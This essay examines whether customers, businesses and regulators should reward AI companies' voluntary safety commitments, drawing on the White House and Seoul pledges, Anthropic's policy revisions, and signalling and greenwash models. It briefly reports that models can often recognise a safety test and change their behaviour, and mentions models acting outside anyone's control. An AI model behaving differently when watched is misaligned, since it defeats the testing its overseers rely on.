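# Rewarding imperfect safety commitments by AI companies: what consumers and regulators can achieve

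## What have AI companies promised about safety, and who can reward or punish them?

AI safety commitments are public statements in which a company says it will do, or refrain from doing, something to reduce harm from its AI. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. (Laws that use the term "frontier developer" define it by computing power and revenue.) The harms include biased output, help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act outside anyone's control. Legislatures have moved slowly on most of these, so the companies' own promises matter more than usual. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and described voluntary commitments as the one in operation for the most capable systems.

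The promises are also incomplete, easy to withdraw and often good for business. Customers, the public and regulators therefore have to decide whether a company deserves any reward for making such promises.

### Four kinds of commitment

Governments brokered the most visible promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Seven of the commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) cover testing by "red teams" (people who attack a system to find its faults), information sharing, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels on AI-generated images and audio, public reporting, and research on risks to society. The eighth, to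 build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, does not restrict what the companies do.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further on severe risks. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, to explain how it will stay below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot. The latest pledge is the White House accord of September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and that the accord adds no legal requirements.

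The companies in Seoul also promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, which sets out dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards they trigger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published one. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's original principle as the if-then commitment, a promise to add a safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, if a model knew enough biology to help somebody make a dangerous weapon, the company was to bring in stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic grouped these protections into numbered levels. In May 2025 it activated the third, which includes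 software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons.

Early versions of Anthropic's RSP also included a stricter promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these documents, judges that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework share the same general structure but vary in rigour and detail.

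Companies also limit what customers may do with a model. They write the limits into a usage policy, which customers must accept to use the service, and often enforce them with software that refuses or flags certain requests. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended both the policy and the safeguards to stop customers from finding new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. A company can lose business by setting such limits, because some customers will want what the policy forbids.

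Finally, companies promise to publish the results of their tests. The sixth commitment of 2023 calls for a report with every significant new model within scope, covering safety evaluations, important limits in performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies usually publish this information in a system card, a report released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can include findings unwelcome to the company. In those for two of its Claude Opus models, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that the models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Since February 2026 the company has also promised a broader report on risk every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues in a chain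 of numbered claims that the danger from its models is low, then lists ways the argument could fail.

### What makes a commitment imperfect

Many of the promises are vague. The 2023 text has companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", with no standard for when a team counts as empowered. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions of their own to score companies. Vague wording can also help a company defend its conduct afterwards. In February 2026 OpenAI classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which on a plain reading of its framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model. OpenAI said that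 the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Gallagher recounts that two outside critics found no ambiguity, but no independent body existed to settle the matter before release.

The commitments are also partial. Where the 2023 pledges mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the products people were using. (For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own best model.) The Seoul text allows a company to withhold details that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society, and it doesn't assign anyone outside the company to weigh the two.

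Companies also do most of the checking themselves. Rost calls this self-referential because the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a mild example. The company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. It designed and ran the comparison itself, then announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal early. That may well be true, and Anthropic has volunteered unflattering facts, such as finishing a round of tests three days late in the framework's first year, but outsiders still learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

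Companies that check their own compliance are also tempted to judge themselves leniently, and stricter promises increase the temptation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's framework, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting that they had them might have forced a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

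Finally, a company can revoke or rewrite most of these promises at will. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the change and their reasons. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes weakened its commitments and others strengthened them. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports.

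The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it treats many of its dated targets as nonbinding public goals.

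Whether this counts as a broken promise depends on what Anthropic promised. A participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, but had never described it as conditional on other companies adopting the same rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust. The company can answer that it always called the policy a living document. Both descriptions fit the record, which is a good reason to read the revision clause of any commitment before its main promises.

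### Why a company would promise anyway

AI companies make safety commitments partly for commercial reasons. The 2023 text describes rigorous testing as essential for "building successful products" and for public confidence. At the signing of the 2026 accord, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." A bank or hospital that uses a model in its daily work has an obvious reason to want a supplier that will not embarrass it.

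Promises also matter to staff. Anthropic says one original purpose of its framework was to make clear to a fast-growing workforce that safeguards were a condition of launching a model. Employees who care about safety can leave if they lose confidence, as senior researchers did at OpenAI in 2024, around the time the company dissolved a team working on how to control far more capable future systems.

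Investors can push AI companies toward caution because they have reason to fear a scandal or a catastrophe. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked share prospectus, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would put off a share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But investors also pay for enormous training runs and expect a return. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whose 2024 argument Gallagher cites, predicted on these grounds that companies would discard their safety frameworks once the frameworks became inconvenient.

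Voluntary promises can also influence the law. A company that has made them can argue that legislation is unnecessary, and President Trump drew much the same conclusion from the 2026 accord when he said that AI firms should police themselves. Early promises can shape the laws that do pass. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union, so if a company writes a workable framework first, regulators may ask its rivals to do what it already does. Anthropic hoped for this effect and calls it a "race to the top".

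### Who holds leverage

Five groups outside AI companies can reward them for safety commitments or punish them for breaking those commitments. The groups differ in what they can offer and in how much they can find out about the companies.

| Who | How they reward | How they punish | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Choose or pay for a product | Cancel, or complain in public | Each spends little and sees little of a company's conduct |
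| Business customers | Sign large contracts | Change supplier, or enforce safety terms in a contract | Switching costs money, and price and performance compete with safety |
| Governments as buyers | Award contracts | Refuse or end contracts | A government may want fewer restrictions on a model, not more |
| Regulators | Offer recognition or lighter supervision | Investigate, fine, issue orders | They need powers from a statute |
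| Courts | Seldom in a position to | Award damages, order a company to act or stop | Somebody must sue, and a law or contract must give the promise legal force |

These decisions vary widely in scale. One person who cancels a subscription costs a company a monthly fee, whereas a single agreement with the accounting firm KPMG made Anthropic's Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. Government bodies do not always have power over companies, either. Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise in testing frontier models, but it cannot block a release or compel a company to disclose anything, and Rost notes that companies can stop cooperating at any time. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

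### Rewarding a promise, rewarding its performance, punishing its breach

Anyone with leverage over an AI company can use it at different moments, and the timing changes what the company has reason to do. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and four joined later, all promising to publish a safety framework. Praise on the day of signing went to every signatory alike. However, METR found only twelve companies with a published framework. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not produced one, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. A customer or government that waited for publication would have rewarded the twelve and given the six a reason to publish.

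Waiting to reward a company until it follows its safety framework requires someone to check that it does, which is much harder than checking that the framework was published. Wang and colleagues could credit companies only for what they disclosed, and the average score for the 2023 pledges was 53%. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure as well as inaction.

Punishing a breach also requires an agreed meaning for the promise, evidence that the company broke it, and somebody with the power to penalize the company. If outsiders punish only outright breaches, a company can escape punishment by rewriting a promise before breaking it. If they punish every revision as harshly as a breach, cautious companies will promise less, and companies that never promised anything will go unpunished.

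A company can also act on safety without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, nine months after it gave up its pledge to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is not equivalent to the old pledge, which covered development as well as release. Still, anyone who rewards conduct, and not only promises, could give Anthropic credit for it.

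Supporters of rewarding imperfect commitments point to changes that followed from them. Anthropic built stronger filters to meet its own framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the first White House pledges "a valuable first step", on the understanding that binding regulation must come next. Supporters also argue that if restraint earns a company nothing, its rivals have no reason to copy it.

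Critics such as Gallagher counter that companies writing their own rules under competitive pressure will converge on the weakest ones. Rewarding their promises then means rewarding image management, which is acting or speaking to look responsible whether or not conduct changes. Such rewards may also persuade voters and legislators that somebody has already dealt with the problem.

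## Does a promise made out of self-interest deserve support?

People who favour rewarding imperfect safety commitments usually accept that companies make them partly for profit. Their case concerns what a reward would lead the companies to do, and it has four premises:

1. AI companies respond to incentives.
2. If customers and governments favour companies with better safety commitments, safer conduct becomes more profitable.
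3. No company offers a flawless set of commitments.
4. When every option has flaws, buyers should favour the better one.

On this argument, customers and governments should favour the company with the better commitments, even if those commitments are partial and serve its own interests.

### Testing the premises

Critics of the industry rarely dispute that companies respond to incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money", and he agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But a reward for safety has to be large enough to matter alongside everything else customers and investors pay for. Karpf favors regulation instead, because rules can reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

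Companies do sometimes give up money. In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). A company might make these choices because it sincerely worries about harm, or because it wants to protect a reputation that it expects to profit from later. The argument for support holds in either case, as long as companies make such choices more often when the choices cost them less.

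It is less certain that rewards make safer conduct more profitable. A company that gains a subscriber does not learn whether the person came for its safety framework or its price. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, point out that one purchase may change a multinational's turnover too little to create an effective incentive. Large customers and organised groups can create a stronger one, particularly if they tell the company why they chose it.

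Customers can reward only what they can see, and a company's promises are easier to see than its safeguards. Timber buyers may face the same problem. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies wood from forests that it considers well managed, but Hassoun reports in *Consumption and Social Change* that critics say it "greenwashes" companies that log old-growth forests. They blame the council's structure, which gives logging companies seats on the board and equal votes in the general assembly. If the critics are right, some shoppers who pay extra for certified wood are funding the damage they hoped to prevent.

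No AI company has flawless commitments, but a buyer can wait or buy from none of them. Buyers who do choose may disagree about which company is better, because one may test its models more thoroughly while another guards its model weights more closely. A hospital worried about wrong answers and a government worried about biological weapons could reasonably rank the two in opposite orders.

### Moral credit and good effects

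People often confuse whether a company deserves moral credit for a promise with whether rewarding the promise has good effects. Immanuel Kant's example of the honest shopkeeper, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), concerns moral credit. The shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, including a child who would not notice being cheated, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant agrees that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but denies that the act has moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that such conduct matches duty only by accident. A shopkeeper motivated only by profit would stop being honest if honesty became unprofitable.

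Philosophers still disagree about how strict Kant's test for moral credit is. Some of his defenders hold that a person can have other motives too, provided that duty would be enough without them. On that view, executives who want both profit and safety could still deserve credit, but not if their rule were to take precautions only when doing so is both right and profitable.

Outsiders can tell a sincere company from a selfish one only when safety and profit conflict, and sometimes not even then. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it cited competitors who would not stop, a reason either kind of company could give. Motives can also differ within a company. An engineer may build a filter out of duty while the executive who funds it acts out of ambition, so Kant's test fits individuals better than the company as a whole.

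A safety promise can do good even if the company made it out of self-interest. Similarly, a parent whose child is charged a fair price has reason to return to the shop whatever the shopkeeper's motives. Repeat business helps keep a self-interested shopkeeper honest, whereas one moved by duty would be honest without it. Rewards therefore influence self-interested companies most, which is the main reason not to dismiss a promise just because it is good for business.

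A company's motives still matter because they help predict whether it will keep its promise. If a company keeps a promise because doing so is profitable, customers should expect it to reconsider when the promise becomes expensive. That is a reason to make support conditional, for example through a one-year contract that the customer renews only after checking whether the company kept its promise.

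### What customers may do with their buying power

Rewards that work also raise a problem, because people can use the same pressure for aims that others reject. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether customers who are entitled to press companies to cut carbon emissions are also entitled to press pharmacies not to stock the morning-after pill, or Wal-Mart not to sell books they find offensive.

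In *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012), the philosopher Waheed Hussain argued that people who try to change society through their purchases are doing something close to legislating, so democratic limits apply to them. Buying power is unequal, and those who have most of it can impose their view of the common good without persuading anybody. In one of his examples, opponents of nuclear power refuse to buy it to make its development too expensive. Hussain thought it was impermissible for them to block it this way, even if they were right about nuclear power.

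He allowed such pressure under six conditions, which Hassoun lists. The campaign must not take away anyone's basic liberties, and it must pursue a reasonable idea of the common good. The formal democratic process must not have already dealt with the issue. The campaigners must make decisions in a representative and deliberative way, develop standards and arguments that could support future legislation, and try to raise awareness and, if necessary, put the issue before legislators.

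A public campaign to favour AI companies that publish their test results could meet these conditions if it drew up its standards openly and asked legislatures to adopt them. A few large customers who privately told a developer which political opinions its model could express would probably not meet them. Hussain exempted people who buy on price and quality alone. That exemption is hard to apply to AI because safety is partly a quality of the product, such as not leaking a customer's files, and partly a protection for strangers, such as refusing to help somebody make a weapon.

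Fink and Schubert reject the exemption. They argue that it would let a campaigner who had violated other people's rights become more moral simply by ceasing to care about others and shopping for the best deal. They also note that Hussain himself credits ordinary price-driven buying with reshaping society, and even with creating new towns and cities. If democratic limits apply because a practice changes society, it is hard to see why price-driven buying should be exempt.

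Other philosophers would give consumers more freedom to act. MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they call market vigilantism, and Matsuo (2023) argues for a restrained version of it. Hassoun observes that corporations already have great influence over many governments, and that legislation may come too late to prevent irreversible harm. But she adds that where institutions are unjust, people who buy in order to change things must actually make them better, not just sincerely believe that they are doing so. On her view, good intentions can't justify a purchase that rewards an empty safety promise.

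Radzik, in *Boycotts and the social enforcement of justice*, argues that the case for a boycott depends on its purpose as well as on whether the complaint is reasonable. Somebody who cancels a subscription to avoid paying for conduct she thinks wrong may need little beyond her own conviction. If she joins thousands of others to punish the company for breaking a promise, they need good evidence that it did, and some sense of proportion. *Business response to ethical consumerism* notes that lower-paid employees may lose jobs they badly need because of a boycott.

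### The race to the top

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says it hoped that announcing its voluntary framework would lead other companies to introduce similar ones. It describes a "race to the top" as one in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards".

The original if-then commitments were supposed to give a company a commercial reason to finish its safeguards, because it could not move to a more powerful model until they were ready. If every company adopted the same rule, they would compete to solve safety problems, because whoever solved them first could release first. Customers could help by favouring the company that moved first, so that its rivals lost business until they caught up.

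There is some evidence that Anthropic's promise influenced its competitors, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's overall strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It is uncertain how much credit Anthropic deserves, because the White House was pressing all three companies for promises in the same year.

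Some critics reply that favouring the most careful company in a race makes the race itself look acceptable. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), responds to AI executives who say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He says he isn't sure what the right course is in such circumstances, but he is sure that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change those circumstances. By that standard, a company needs to do more than make a safer product to earn support.

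Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Karpf objects to letting the leading company set the terms, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Customers add to the difficulty, because paying for a carefully tested model also helps fund the next, more powerful one.

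According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The strength of this argument depends on how long Anthropic's lead would be and how it would use it. CA23 believes that Anthropic plans to build the most capable AI it can control and then pause to work on safety, and expects its lead at that point to be less than a month. CA23 infers the plan from Anthropic's behaviour, and the length of the lead is a forecast. If CA23 is right about both, customers who favour Anthropic do more to speed up the race than to give it time for safety research. The case for favouring Anthropic would then depend mainly on whether rivals keep copying its safeguards.

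### The best of a bad field

In a race to the top, companies are also judged against one another, and the best of them may still be dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that a company can be the best available and still "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic could manage if the problem is one that careful operation and real concern for safety can solve, but he considers the outlook grim for everyone if it is much harder than that.

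Anthropic could come first in every comparison with other AI companies and still fall short of what some of its own researchers think necessary. In September 2026, Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably act as people intend) and was not clearly on track to have one.

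Comparing companies with each other also has a practical weakness, because the leader needs only to stay slightly ahead of the second, and the order stays the same if everyone's standards fall together. A fixed standard avoids this, but if no company can meet it, none gains anything by coming closer. Buyers can use both. A hospital could refuse to let any model recommend drug doses until it passed a fixed test, and still choose the more careful supplier for routine paperwork.

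### The case for rewarding none of them

In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, argues that customers should boycott the technology rather than compare companies. He says the leading companies are, by their own admission, doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. He cites Hubinger's statement as evidence that they have no serious plan for the risks, and believes that the US government, which he considers too close to the industry, has none either.

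Marcus fears AI catastrophes such as engineered pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on critical infrastructure, though he does not expect AI to wipe out humanity. He thinks today's models are too unreliable for the power people are giving them. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, untrustworthy AI until there are better technical and political answers. The boycott would be temporary, and he treats it as a last resort in case government action fails. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying it is time to make a deal with China.

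Customers who follow Marcus in boycotting all generative AI avoid funding the race and do not have to settle for the least bad company, but they give up the power to favour one company over another. The boycott of ChatGPT earlier in 2026 left users free to switch to a rival, whereas a general boycott penalises careful and careless companies alike. If only the customers who care about safety leave, companies will have even less reason to compete on it.

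The terms for ending the boycott matter for the same reason. Marcus writes of lifting it when "the frontier labs get their house in order", which no single company can bring about. He also doubts that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, can become reliable without a new approach, so better safeguards on existing products might not satisfy him. A deal with China would require action from a government he says he has lost faith in. Boycotters could create a stronger incentive by publishing conditions that each company could meet separately and returning to any company that met them.

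### When silence is safer than a promise

Punishing companies for broken promises can discourage them from making any. A participant in an online forum proposed a watchdog that would keep a "wall of shame" for companies that retreated from their safety commitments. Another participant, who already tracked such commitments, replied that this would deter companies from promising anything specific enough to check. He added that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some is usually better than one that never makes any.

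A large penalty for breaking promises can discourage a self-interested company from making ones it would probably keep. Suppose that a promise earns the company goodwill worth *g*, that breaking it causes a loss of *L*, and that the company expects to keep it with probability *p*. Leaving aside the cost of the safeguard, the promise is worth *g* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and staying silent is worth nothing. If the loss from breaking a promise is ten times the gain from making it, the company does better to stay silent unless it is more than 90% sure of keeping its word. Companies are often less sure than that about promises on future models, which are among the most useful to outsiders.

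Critics can cause a milder version of the same problem without punishing anybody. If they campaign for a commitment, dismiss it as worthless once a company makes it, and then ask for a new one, other companies have little reason to respond.

As a remedy, a participant in the forum discussion suggested scoring every company on the same list of actions, whether or not it had promised them. The scores would go in a table with a row for each action and a column for each company. A cell would be green if the company had taken the action, orange if it had only promised to, and black if it had done neither. The table below compares this approach with punishing broken promises alone and with giving credit for actions alone.

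| What the company does | Punish broken promises only | Green, orange and black | Credit actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises and acts | No penalty | Green | Credit |
| Acts without promising | No penalty | Green | Credit |
| Promises and does not act | Penalty | Orange | No credit |
| Neither promises nor acts | No penalty | Black | No credit |

Under the colour scheme, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, but it can turn a black cell orange with a promise it doesn't intend to keep. The participant who tracked commitments thought nearly all of them were too weak or vague to be worth much, and he feared that a company could follow its own policy and still be unsafe. He concluded that outsiders should focus on what companies do.

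Giving credit only for actions follows that advice, and some published ratings of AI companies already score conduct. But this approach treats a company that broke a promise no worse than one that made none, even though customers may have signed contracts because of the promise. A scorer could also penalize broken promises, but by much less than it credits the action itself. Companies that did the work would then score higher than those that promised nothing and did nothing, even if they occasionally missed a commitment, and the silent companies would get no credit for their silence.

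## How can outsiders tell a credible commitment from image management?

A score based on conduct shows customers what a company has already done. Many important promises concern models that nobody has built yet, so outsiders also have to judge whether the company is likely to keep its word. A commitment is credible if the company would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. A company that is managing its image can use exactly the same words, so outsiders can rarely tell the two apart from the wording alone.

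### When only sincere companies make a promise

In a signalling model that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, employers treat a degree as a sign of ability because weaker students find it harder to earn one. A safety commitment can be a sign of good intentions in the same way, provided that a company loses more by making an empty promise than by making a sincere one.

Suppose that some companies mean to keep a promise and others do not, and that customers cannot tell them apart. Any company that makes the promise receives a reward worth *R*, in contracts, goodwill or lighter supervision. A sincere company then pays a cost *c* to keep its word, for example by building safeguards and delaying a launch. An insincere company avoids that cost, but there is a probability *p* that somebody catches it. If so, it loses *F* through cancelled contracts, fines or damage to its name, so its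 expected loss is *pF*. (In the earlier formula for staying silent, *p* was the chance that a company would keep its promise. Here it is the chance of detection.)

Promising earns the sincere company *R* − *c* and the insincere one *R* − *pF* on average, while silence earns both of them nothing. The sincere company promises if *R* is at least as large as *c*. The insincere company stays silent if *R* is smaller than *pF*. A promise therefore separates the two only if

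*c* ≤ *R* < *pF*.

Suppose a promise brings in $10 million and costs $6 million to keep. A company that breaks it has a 30% chance of being caught and losing $40 million, for an expected loss of $12 million. A company that intends to keep the promise gains $4 million by making it, while one that intends to break it can expect to lose $2 million, so only the sincere company promises. The table shows how this changes with the reward and the quality of the checking.

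| Reward | Chance of detection | Sincere company's gain | Insincere company's average gain | Who promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 30% | $4 million | −$2 million | Only the sincere |
| $15 million | 30% | $9 million | $3 million | Both |
| $15 million | 40% | $9 million | −$1 million | Only the sincere |
| $5 million | 10% | −$1 million | $1 million | Only the insincere |

Raising the reward to $15 million without more checking gives the insincere company a reason to make the commitment. To deter it, the chance of detection has to rise above 37.5%, or the loss on detection above $50 million. Customers and governments who want to reward safety commitments more generously therefore need to spend more on checking them.

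The outcome is worse in the last row, where detection is unlikely. A modest reward can attract only companies that do not intend to keep their word, because it does not cover the cost of doing the promised work. A larger reward would also attract sincere companies, but customers still could not tell the two kinds apart. Abolishing the reward would not help customers either, since neither kind of company would then have a reason to promise anything.

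Good checking can also lead a selfish company to keep its promise. If the insincere company in the first row could keep the promise for the same $6 million, it would do better to keep it than to risk an average loss of $12 million. It would then be honest out of self-interest, like Kant's shopkeeper. A company that had already made the promise would still prefer to break it if the safeguards would cost $20 million, perhaps because they would delay its best product.

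The model leaves out a lot. Outsiders don't know *p* precisely, and a company may not know *c* when it makes a promise about future models. The company can be sincere at first and later find the cost has grown, which is one way to read Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

### Four tests of a promise

Based on the model, outsiders might judge a commitment by whether it is specific, whether it requires the company to give something up now, whether others can check it, and whether it is hard to withdraw.

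Outsiders can detect a breach only if the commitment is specific enough to show what would count as one. OpenAI's dispute with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on this kind of ambiguity about what a commitment required. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

Spending money now can be evidence that a company is sincere, but only if it costs insincere companies more. A $5 million donation to safety research costs every donor the same, so an insincere company will make it whenever it expects to gain more than $5 million in return. Paying outsiders for each flaw they find costs more if a company has neglected its security. Turning down valuable business, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, can also be informative, because a company that cared only about revenue would have less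 reason to do it.

Outside checks raise the chance of detection. Rost applies three conditions for accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. In the model, the first two raise *p* and the third supplies *F*. Rost judges that none of the three holds for AI companies' voluntary commitments, though he stresses that the ratings are one analyst's. He also notes that models can often recognise a safety test and change their behaviour, and that a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Even an honest auditor with full access may therefore miss a problem.

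The last test matters because a company that can rewrite a promise just before breaking it may never incur *F*. Backing out is harder if the promise is written into a contract or law, or if an outside body has to approve changes.

Companies' commitments often pass some of these tests and fail others. The table applies the tests to three of the 2023 White House commitments and to Anthropic's former pledge to pause.

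| Commitment | Specific | Costly now | Checkable by others | Hard to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but a withdrawal would be visible |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Partly | Yes, if the company does the work | Hardly | No |
| Empower trust and safety teams | No | No | No | No |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Largely | Partly | Partly | No |

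The promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws is the easiest to check. Wang and colleagues reduced it to whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether any existing scheme covered its AI systems. Anyone can answer both questions by reading the scheme's rules. But the promise is narrow, and a company could pay for reports of flaws without fixing them.

The commitment on model weights mentions detecting threats from insiders and limiting staff access, but sets no level of protection. Eleven of the sixteen signatories scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have had excellent security and kept quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Customers cannot tell those companies from careless ones, but an auditor bound to secrecy might be able to. The outside auditors that companies have promised under the 2026 accord could help if they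 have enough access.

Anthropic's pledge was more specific than most because it stated both a condition and a consequence. Building the required safeguards cost money, but the pause would cost nothing until Anthropic judged that a model had triggered it, and the company could change the pledge before then.

Outsiders can learn little about a company from a commitment that fails these tests, but the company may still be sincere. It may have signed vague wording because a government wrote it that way, or because it did not yet know what a good safeguard would look like. A commitment also needs more than checkability to be credible. Anyone could see which Seoul signatories had failed to publish a safety framework, but the pledge carried no penalty, so those companies had little to fear unless customers or governments chose to act.

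### Telling only the good news

A company can also mislead people without breaking a promise or saying anything false. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while holding back the bad, so that its image is better than its performance. One of their examples is Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed the systems on only three of its 26 cruise ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

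A voluntary US government scheme for reporting greenhouse gases allowed the same thing on a larger scale. Companies could report on single projects and leave out their total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participating electric utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside the scheme cut their emissions over the same period.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager learns some of the results before the public does. He may publish or withhold what he knows, but he cannot lie, because outsiders can verify what he publishes. If he reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. With probability *α*, the activist finds out what the manager knew and imposes a penalty *P* if he hid a failure.

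The manager's choice is interesting only when he knows of one success and one failure. The most he can gain by hiding the failure is the difference in value between a good result and a bad one, which Lyon and Maxwell write as *u* − *d*. He compares the gain with the expected penalty, *αP*, much as the insincere company in the signalling model compares *R* with *pF*. He always publishes the success alone if there is no penalty, and never does if the expected penalty is at least *u* − *d*.

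Penalties high enough to stop a manager from greenwashing may lead him to publish nothing rather than everything. The company goes silent if *r*, the probability outsiders assign to each activity succeeding, is greater than 1/(2 − *θ*), where *θ* is the probability that the manager knows the result. Suppose outsiders expect success 80% of the time. If the manager learns only half of the results, the threshold is about 67%, and the company says nothing. If he learns 90% of them, the threshold rises to about 91%, and the company publishes both its success and its failure.

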